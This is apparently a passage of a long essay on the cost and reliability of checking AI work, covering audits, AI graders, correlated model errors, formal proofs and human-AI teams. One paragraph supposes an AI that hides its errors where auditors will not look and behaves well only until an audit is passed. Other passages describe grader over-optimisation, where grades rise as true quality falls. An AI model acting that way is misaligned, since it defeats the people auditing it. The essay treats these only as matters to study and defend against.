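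The best-known evidence on people comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, use "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks AI handles well and tasks that look equally hard but it handles badly. On product-development tasks inside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 were about 25 percent faster and their work scored about 30 percent higher. Another 373 consultants got a task chosen to lie outside the frontier. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes whose details changed the answer.

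| Group | Correct | Average time | Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 min | 7.3 |

The graders who scored coherence didn't know the right answer. Among the consultants who got it wrong, they gave higher scores to those who used AI, so the AI may have made the mistakes harder for the next reader to catch. Lijo calculates that using AI on this task was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong recommendation took less than about 48 minutes, which is unlikely for advice to a chief executive.

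In the model, people who trust the AI too much work faster and are wrong more often, as the consultants were, but the experiment can't show whether too much trust was the cause. Consultants with an accurate view of GPT-4 would also have checked little if a wrong answer had little consequence for them. The firm did attach rewards to performance. The bottom 5 percent lost a form of recognition that counts towards bonuses, and supervisors heard about the top 20 percent. Still, a wrong answer in a made-up case can't do the harm that bad advice to a client would. Varying the stakes, or telling some participants how often the AI got this task wrong, could separate the explanations. The size of the drop in accuracy is also specific to GPT-4 as it was in April 2023.

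### When the worker and the employer want different things

An employee who skips a check saves their own time, while the employer bears most of the damage. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses two numbers between 0 and 1: d, the probability of giving the task to the AI, and s, the effort put into checking the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand. Let p_w and p_a be the chances that the worker and the AI get the task right, and φ(s) the chance that a check catches an AI error. The task then succeeds with probability

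(1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w].

The worker weighs success against effort. For any fixed amount of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. The worker therefore chooses between doing the work by hand, delegating it and checking the results, and delegating it without checking. If delegating more lowers the payoff, a slight improvement in the AI can make it raise the payoff instead, and the worker then switches from doing every task by hand to doing none. Adding a penalty that grows with the square of the share delegated makes the change gradual, but some workers still delegate more than is good for their employer.

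In Huang and colleagues' example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 points more to the employer, who counts only 30 percent of the worker's effort as a loss. Before AI, two workers are equally valuable to the employer if doing the task by hand takes each of them 2.5 points of effort.

Neither of the two workers is lazy or mistaken about the AI. One checks too poorly for checking to be worth the effort. Blind delegation saves this worker 2.5 points of effort and loses them 1.4 points through the lower success rate, so they delegate. The employer loses 2.6 points and recovers only 0.75. The other worker, the best checker in the example's range, delegates and then catches 58 percent of the AI's errors. That raises the success rate to 80 percent and leaves the employer about 1.7 points better off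 than before.

A better AI can even lower the success rate. Suppose a fast worker who checks poorly needs only 1 point of effort to do the task by hand and succeeds 75 percent of the time. If the AI is right 65 percent of the time, delegating isn't worth it. If the AI improves to 70 percent, delegating saves the worker 1 point of effort and loses only 0.7 points in success, so the worker switches and the success rate falls to 70 percent.

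These losses arise because the AI is less reliable than the worker. Once p_a exceeds p_w, even blind delegation is better than manual work for both sides under the same formulas. Checking still adds (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w to the chance of success, but this gain shrinks towards zero as the AI nears perfection. So the model is most useful for tasks that people still do better than the AI.

In the model, employers can reduce the damage by paying for checking directly, which leads more workers to check. To do this, employers must observe the effort, but in practice they may see only signs of it, such as how long a document was open. Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician fully matched the experts' findings on 17 cases. With AI, the clinician matched them on 15 and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them on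 14. The fit implies that the clinician caught only 9 percent of the AI's errors, but a difference of two cases in one person's readings is too little evidence to confirm the theory.

### Auditing a sample

Once the error rate is below the threshold, checking every draft is a waste, but someone has to establish that the rate is that low by auditing a sample, which means checking it thoroughly. If the error rate is q, the chance that n audited drafts are all clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. Being 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than q requires this chance to be at most 5 percent, which takes about 3/q audits, all of them clean. For the threshold of 0.85 percent, that is 352 audits.

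If each audit takes 15 minutes, auditing 352 drafts takes 88 hours, however many the AI produces. A firm that needs ten drafts a month would take almost three years to collect that sample, while one that produces thousands a day could collect it in a morning and then stop checking. So when a job moves from checking every draft to auditing a sample, the work no longer grows with the AI's output.

The test is also hard to pass. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5 percent is good enough to leave unchecked, but it has only a 17 percent chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. If the auditors allow one defect, they need about 560 audits. If they catch only half of the defects, as people did when checking web agents, they need about 700 clean audits. The number also rises with the stakes. If a defect that gets through wastes a thousand hours, certification takes about 36,000 clean audits.

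Very rare failures take a lot of testing to measure, as driverless cars show. In *Driving to Safety*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to deaths on American roads, which occur about 1.09 times per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do that. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, and the safer the cars are, the longer it takes.

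By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several American cities. That is plenty for judging injuries. The taxis were in about 180 injury crashes, 82 percent fewer than the 1,020 or so that average human drivers would have had. The mileage is much less useful for judging deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would have had only about three over that distance. Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries.

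A good safety record also applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the US insurers' safety institute, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes. For crashes of all kinds, the rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the cities where Waymo operates get hardly any snow. Because Waymo can collect a sample like this only by putting the cars on the road, it uses other methods to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and treats the road record as confirmation afterwards.

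### When errors are hidden, related or deliberate

An average error rate can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose that in Lijo's example 90 percent of drafts have an error rate of 0.1 percent and the other 10 percent have an error rate of 10 percent, for an average of 1.09 percent. A worker who can't tell the two kinds apart should check every draft for 75 seconds, which cuts the average time lost to checking and errors from 6.5 minutes per draft to 6.4. A worker who can tell them apart should check only the risky ones, for 12.3 minutes each, which cuts it to 2.4 minutes. Knowing where the AI is likely to go wrong saves far more time here than checking everything a little. The jagged frontier makes this hard to know, even for people working in their own field, as the consultants outside it were.

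The detection curve assumes that a checker will find any defect given enough time. If the checker could recognise only half of them, 5.85 percent of drafts would still go out with a defect after the best check at an error rate of 10 percent, and 1.85 percent would at an error rate of 2 percent. A better AI does improve quality in this case, because the checker was missing the other half. People also tend to overlook rare things, as baggage screeners do, so k may rise as the AI improves. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the logarithmic rule failed, but over-trust never made the work slower or better.

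Errors may also be related. In the test with AI reviewers, the AI that wrote the drafts made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. If the briefs count as independent, its error rate is below 2.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But they came from only 20 sets of filings. If the AI would get either all or none of the briefs from a set right, there are only 20 independent results, and the limit rises to 14 percent. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, so auditors would have to start the count again, which would give them regular work as long as developers keep releasing new models.

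These formulas don't account for an AI that puts its errors where nobody will look. If it could tell an audit from ordinary work, 352 clean audits would show nothing about the rest. Auditors can prevent this by drawing the sample at random after the AI has delivered the work. The limit on the error rate then holds for that batch whatever the AI's strategy, provided the auditors can recognise the defects. It doesn't hold for the next batch, because the AI could behave well only until it passed, so the audits have to continue. If auditors check a random 5 percent of drafts and find every defect in them, an average of 19 defective drafts will get through before they catch one. A large firm could absorb that loss at ten hours per draft, but auditing a sample isn't enough if a single defect could ruin the firm.

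## Can AI do the checking itself?

Checking is expensive when it takes a person's time. An AI checker takes seconds and costs little, so if it were as accurate as a person, hardly anyone would pay a person to do the same check.

### Measuring the gap in machines

For a language model, the generation-verification gap is the accuracy it gains by checking its own answers. The usual definition comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, who had a model answer each question 128 times and then grade each of its answers once. They kept the answers with high grades and calculated

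gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers.

The accuracy across all the answers is the accuracy to expect from a single attempt, so the gap between it and the model's accuracy with its own check shows how much the check helps. The same formula works when a second model does the grading.

Whether a check helps depends on how it treats right and wrong answers. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The accuracy after filtering is

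pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

which is higher than p exactly when a is greater than b. So even a poor checker can help, provided it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Haiku 4.5 failed this condition in Zhang and colleagues' simulations on Humanity's Last Exam.

Song and colleagues found large differences between tasks. The table shows results for Qwen-2, a family of open models from Alibaba, on trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles.

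| Model size (parameters) | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gain from filtering | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Sudoku puzzles are hard to solve and easy to check, but only the largest model gained anything from checking. The smaller ones apparently couldn't do even this easy check. On trivia, no model gained as much as one point.

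The gap can also be negative, meaning that a model is worse at checking answers than at producing them. When the smallest models checked their own answers to school mathematics problems, the answers they selected were usually no better than their first ones, and sometimes worse. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) notes that West and colleagues had already described this kind of reversal in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2024), subtitled "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand".

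Conversely, a model can be good at checking answers it can't produce. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to tell correct round trips from incorrect ones in the Hamiltonian cycle problem. It ranked the correct trip above the incorrect one in 99 percent of new pairs, but could not produce a single correct trip itself. A model can therefore be better at either checking or producing, and the complexity of the task doesn't determine which.

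When Song and colleagues trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, possibly because the models had settled on wrong answers to some questions. A model that checks only itself receives no new information, so corrections eventually have to come from elsewhere.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

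Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The checkers caught a much smaller share of the errors when a stronger model had written the answer. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B.

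The formula above shows how much this matters. Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, the strong one is right 80 percent of the time, and the checker accepts 90 percent of right answers from either. Filtering then raises the weak model's accuracy to 80.8 percent and the strong model's to only 81.3 percent. Zhou and colleagues found a similar narrowing on fairly easy mathematics problems, where the gap between a smaller and a larger Gemma model shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5 with GPT-4o as the checker.

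Their explanation is that weak models contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes, while a strong model that makes an early mistake reasons consistently from it to a wrong answer. Similarly, the consultants' wrong recommendations scored higher for coherence when AI had helped write them.

A problem's difficulty mainly affects whether a checker recognises right answers. Checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they often rejected a right answer because their own was wrong. The checkers had made such a mistake in 39 percent of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. A more capable checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and on hard verbal problems the checkers did worse than guessing.

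GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a checker than a model with 7 billion parameters when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when a strong model had written the answers. In those cases, neither checker raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. These models are now old, and today's would do better on the same problems. But Song and colleagues also found that checking helps more when the checker is larger and less when the model writing the answers is larger, so checking need not become more effective as both improve.

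### Checking facts

A model can sometimes recognise a correct answer that it can't produce, so checking can help even with facts, though the trivia results suggest otherwise. Davidson and colleagues showed this by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and testing them throughout. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. With more training on the same facts, most of them closed this gap. Training on unrelated facts opened it again, because the models lost the ability to produce the answer sooner than the ability to recognise it.

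Well-known models can also check real facts better than they can produce them. GPT 5.4 gave the right final score for only half of a sample of basketball games from around 2013. When Davidson and colleagues showed it a score, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the incorrect ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, asking the model about each claim separately favours the right person 70 percent of the time, favours the wrong one 2.4 percent of the time, and otherwise settles nothing. The gap between checking and producing is small for facts that appear very often in the training data, because the models can produce those too, and for winning lottery numbers, because the models can neither produce nor check them well.

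This conflicts with Song and colleagues less than it seems to, because their models graded their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves. A model is probably more likely to accept its own mistakes than someone else's, so it may be useful for checking other people's facts but poor at checking its own.

An AI checker working from memory could also pass a report that is out of date. After Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a new answer, the models gave only the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and the new one when checking. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed traces of this with weekly music charts, where they were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier or later. Letting the checker look things up should help, but Davidson and colleagues didn't test that.

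### What happens when a model optimises against the check

A developer who can't consult the ground truth, the fact that finally settles whether an output was right, needs a proxy verifier, an imperfect stand-in such as a model that grades answers. The simplest way to use one is best-of-N selection, which means generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest grade. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculate how much an imperfect grader loses. Let G be an answer's true quality and P its grade, both in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If both follow a normal distribution jointly, then

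G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z is noise unrelated to the grades. Choosing the highest grade leaves Z at zero on average, so the expected true quality of the chosen answer is

ρ × (expected highest grade among N answers).

If grades have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, picking the answer with the highest grade gains half as much quality as a perfect check would. The top-graded of 100 answers has a grade about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its true quality is about 1.25 above. A perfect check would reach the same quality with six answers.

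In this model, more selection always helps, only more slowly. Real graders have blind spots, and heavy selection tends to pick work they overrate. Reddy and Karmakar showed this with tiny programs, whose true scores can be found by running them. In a language with six commands, a simple grader's choices improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse. At 2,048 candidates, the program it chose had a true score of 0.10, while the best candidate scored 0.83. In a richer language, though, the same kind of grader's choices stopped improving at about 256 candidates but didn't get significantly worse, and a better grader's choices were still improving at 4,096.

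They also tested language models that judged Python programs without running them. When Haiku 4.5 chose between two candidates, its choices scored 84 percent as high as the best available, and when it chose among 32, they scored 73 percent as high. A stronger judge, Sonnet 4.6, fell only from 86 to 82 percent, which could be chance. The test included no attempts to deceive the judge, but on 13 percent of the problems where the candidates differed in quality, at least one of the 32 got a grade of 0.8 or more despite a true score of 0.2 or less.

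Reddy and Karmakar conclude that selection is a greater danger than deliberate deception. But they compared the most overrated of 32 honest programs with attempts at deception that mostly turned out to be correct code, and this comparison favours their conclusion.

Training puts more pressure on a grader than selection does, because the model shifts towards whatever earns high grades. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed grader, the grades rose while the true score fell by 90 percent. When they kept updating the grader with true results for a tenth of the work, the model's true score was six times as high as with the fixed grader. Updating the grader with the same number of verdicts from an AI judge worked less well.

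For code, running the program gives the true result. In fields without an equivalent, people may have to supply the true results, which is a different job from auditing a random sample to estimate an error rate. In the richer test language, the grader improved more from 300 true results for programs it had picked than from 3,000 for random programs. This advantage disappeared on ordinary Python code, where the grader was so weak that the programs it picked revealed little.

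### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second model is a poor check on the first if both make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Across 349 models on harder questions, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this agreement, but they can't easily explain why models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

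Suppose a model gets 10 percent of such questions wrong, and an equally accurate second model answers them as a check, with someone investigating every disagreement. If the errors are independent and random, both models give the same wrong answer on 0.33 percent of the questions, and those errors get through. If the second model fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, 3 percent of the questions get through with a wrong answer. That is nine times as many, even though each model still gets only 10 percent of the questions wrong.

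Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it accepts the errors it shares with them. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong when it would have answered incorrectly itself, so a weaker model may be an unreliable judge of a stronger one.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 for stock market closing prices. Each model was right more than 90 percent of the time, but both were wrong on the same question more than twice as often as chance would predict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to high effort and told to avoid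 its known weaknesses. The paper counts departures from human raters' scores as errors, so part of the overlap may come from conventions that the raters followed but never wrote down. A person who knows those conventions would add something that a third AI grader would not.

Combining different checks helps a little. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed three differently worded checks, the largest Qwen-2 model gained 3.7 points on school mathematics, compared with 2.5 points using the best single check.

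### Tests and proofs

Shared mistakes matter much less when the verdict doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Running a program's tests is a common example, although METR's maintainers often found that code that passed wasn't good enough to accept. A formal proof can cover every input at once, and Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are especially well suited to writing such proofs. If a model invents a false step, the proof checker, which mechanically tests every step, rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine thoroughly, so nobody has to trust the model or read the proof.

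Until recently, the obstacle to formally verifying software was the labour it took. Verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such work. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

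OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how researchers automatically turned existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the test program fail. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and while writing them Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

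The seL4 proof shows that the system does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that programs don't crash, so the 20 person-years spent on seL4 aren't directly comparable. Theorem's *lf-lean* project offers a closer comparison. It translated a textbook's 1,276 formal statements from one proof language to another and proved the translations correct. Theorem reports that this took about two person-days of human effort and estimates that it would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand.

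### What a proof leaves open

A proof checker accepts a valid proof of any statement, including a useless one. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the checker would accept a proof that it does. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this, but someone has to notice that the requirement is missing.

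*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions about AI-written proofs: whether the verifier accepts the proof, whether what it proves refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what people wanted. Software can answer the first exactly and test the second roughly, but it can't settle the third by inspecting the code. For example, a condition that is true of every number passes both automatic tests even though it doesn't rule anything out.

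A specification can also be wrong in less obvious ways. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model wrote "less than" where the specification needed "at most", which excluded a valid input, so a proof based on it would not cover that input. The same thing happens in mathematics. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not contain the theorem claimed in their papers.

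*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists what the proofs for the 123 libraries cover. They establish that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A program could meet these conditions and still produce the wrong output, such as an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle. The proofs also don't cover the parts of a library that the test programs never use, or any behaviour of an actual processor that the model omits.

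The specifications took little work here because they already existed in another form. Nobody wants a program to crash, and the fuzzing tests defined what to run. For the translated textbook, the software derived each specification from the original text. New software often has no such original, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying and modelling the system. Their employer sells formal verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but Wayne (2026), who teaches these methods, makes a similar point in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. People have to identify a property before they can verify it, and some properties can't be expressed in a given specification language.

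AI can draft specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that chose what to prove about three existing programs, wrote the specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human work. In the process, they found real bugs in a drone autopilot. ScienceToStartup summarises a test in which Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 percent of a benchmark's problems. On the part of the benchmark that was itself correct, 81.3 percent also passed the benchmark's own scoring.

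People make mistakes in specifications too, and an AI may soon make fewer. But an AI can only infer what a client wants from what the client has said or done. If the client hasn't decided whether a cancelled order should count as a sale, no proof can settle the question. Setting the goal still requires this kind of judgment, even when every technical check is automatic.

### What a person could add

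Machines have taken over the checks that have an exact criterion, such as running tests and confirming the steps of a formal proof, and a person who repeated them would only introduce errors. Machines still make mistakes when judging reasoning in ordinary language, facts and the quality of code. A person could catch some of what they miss, but that doesn't mean anyone would pay them to do so.

Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of its drafts and an AI checker catches nine in ten of them. About 1 percent of the remaining drafts will then contain a serious mistake. With the costs in Lijo's example, a human check of those drafts is barely worthwhile. The mistakes the AI checker misses are also likely to be less obvious. If they take a person ten minutes to find on average instead of five, the error rate needed to justify a check rises from 0.85 to 1.7 percent, and a human check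 is no longer worthwhile. An AI checker can therefore remove most of the demand for routine human checking without being as good as a person. A human check would still be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm.

People can also improve the automatic checks by supplying true results to keep a grader accurate and by deciding what a specification should require. Neither job grows in proportion to the AI's output. The same specification can be used to check every later version of a program until someone wants the program to do something else.

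## Does a human check improve the result when the AI is the better performer?

People who work with AI usually do better than people who work without it, but worse than the stronger of the two partners would do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found this pattern in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026 update), across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people without it by a Hedges' g of 0.53, which is the gap between the two average scores divided by the usual spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70 percent of people without it.

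The comparison with the stronger partner is more relevant to checking. Human-AI teams trailed the better of the two by g = 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52), so the average team would do worse than about 64 percent of the better partner's solo results. This estimate is based on only 171 comparisons from 54 experiments, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the deficit to 0.20. The method may also account for a little of the deficit. If two partners are equally good, one will score higher by chance, and the team is then compared with that higher score. With 50 scores per partner, this alone would produce an apparent deficit of about 0.08.

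The same researchers' original 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments and found a deficit of 0.23. Teams beat the better partner by 0.46 when the human was better alone, but trailed by 0.54 when the AI was. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of those experiments predate today's language models and that their results varied very widely. But the 2026 update of the meta-analysis, which shares almost no studies with the original, found a deficit at least as large.

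The update also examines which study features were associated with better results. People gained more from AI when the AI was the stronger partner, as one would expect of a better adviser. That gain is measured against people working alone, so it doesn't conflict with the 2024 split. Teams in which the human and the AI handled different parts of the task did better on both measures. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers, and paid online participants gained less than others. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory because the features overlap and the analysis didn't correct for testing many of them. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

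### When a weaker judge can help

A person who is less accurate than the AI can still improve its work. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the person in 80, and their errors are independent. In 8 cases the AI is wrong and the person is right, in 18 the AI is right and the person is wrong, and in 2 both are wrong. If the person overrides the AI in 6 of the 8 cases and in 4 of the 18, the team gets 92 right. If the person overrides the AI in a random half of the cases where they disagree, the team gets 85 right.

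Now suppose the person is also wrong on 7 of the 10 cases the AI gets wrong. The person can then correct only 3 of the AI's errors and could overturn 13 of its right answers. With the same skill at choosing when to override, the team gets about 89 right, slightly worse than the AI alone. To improve the result, a weaker judge therefore has to make different errors from the AI and also know when to override it.

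The general condition is simple. Let A be the AI's accuracy, s the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. The team beats the AI only if

(1 − A)s > Af.

If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, a human check improves the result only when s, the share of wrong answers the person corrects, is more than nine times f, the share of right answers the person spoils. If the AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, s has to be more than 999 times f, so a person who corrects half of the errors must spoil fewer than about one right answer in 2,000. AI checkers that filter answers meet an easier condition, since they only have to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. The condition is stricter for a person because overriding a right answer puts a mistake in its place, while a filter only discards the answer.

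In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) study teams of a person and an AI that keep any answer on which both agree. They prove that when the AI is the more accurate partner, the team is more accurate than the AI alone exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. They also examine seven medical datasets in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer.

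| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Clinicians kept their own answer against the AI: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |
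| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |

Clinicians working with the AI did worse than the AI alone in all four tasks where the AI was better, but did better than either alone in the three where the clinicians were at least as good. The spinal result comes from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, and five of the seven studies simulated the AI's advice.

The knee radiologists lost more by ignoring good advice from the AI than by accepting bad advice, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed their answer in only 46 of 284. Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest a different problem. The team could have beaten the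 AI easily if the radiologists had been able to tell which answer to trust. Both partners were wrong in only 83 of 1,548 readings, so always choosing correctly between them would have given 95 percent accuracy.

### How different the errors have to be

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to put a number on the overlap that a team can tolerate. They consider teams that combine two answers according to how confident each partner is. Let ρ be the correlation between the partners' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both partners always fail on the same cases. Their theorem says that the team can beat its better member only if ρ is below a threshold ρ*. For two equally accurate partners who do little better than guess at yes-or-no questions,

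ρ* ≈ a,

where a is their accuracy. Two partners who are right 55 percent of the time would need a correlation below about 0.55. If there are ten possible answers instead of two, the threshold falls to a third of that.

Guo and colleagues also apply the rule to partners who are right 80 percent of the time, but the formula is exact only when accuracy is near chance. At 80 percent, the fuller version of the formula gives a threshold of 3.2, which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

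Even near chance, the cut-off is probably less sharp than the theorem implies. If each partner has a noisy impression of the case and the noise follows a joint normal distribution, averaging the two impressions helps at least slightly unless the noise is identical. Two partners at the threshold would improve from 55 percent to about 55.3 percent.

The threshold works better as a rough guide to when the gain becomes too small to matter. Guo and colleagues tested it on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model. Combining their answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percent when ρ was below the threshold. When ρ was above it, the average gain was 0.3 percent, which could be chance. The theorem doesn't cover partners who talk and arrive at an answer that neither had at first. It also assumes that confidence is a good sign of accuracy, which is often untrue of chatbots.

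### What radiologists know that the AI doesn't

A doctor may have information that the AI lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment with 227 professional radiologists to measure how much this information helps. The radiologists judged chest X-rays with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, such as vital signs, lab results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the scan. The AI had only the X-ray, but its predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists.

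The clinical history improved the radiologists' judgments. The AI's predictions influenced those judgments but didn't improve them on average. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. More evidence can't make someone who weighs it correctly do worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly.

Agarwal and colleagues find that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own readings. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, sees a faint shadow, and puts the chance of disease at 70 percent. The AI's prediction is also 70 percent, based on the same shadow. If the two estimates were independent, the combined probability would be 84 percent, but if the AI's prediction adds no new information, it is still 70. In the paper's model, giving the AI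 too little weight can only reduce the benefit of its advice, while treating its predictions as independent can make the advice harmful.

Because radiologists make mistakes when they combine the AI's prediction with other evidence, the best arrangement is to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence properly, many more cases would go to radiologists working with the AI. The AI was an image classifier built before today's chatbots, and it lacked the clinical history because privacy law and logistics made that data hard to obtain for training. A hospital that gives its AI the full record would remove some of the radiologists' advantage.

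### Good advice and bad advice

Doctors can roughly match the AI when its advice is presented in a better way. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing who produced them.

| Condition | Average score |
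|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's lead over the assisted doctors could be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out that the doctors added something, but it found no evidence that they did. Among doctors who answered first, the AI's comments raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

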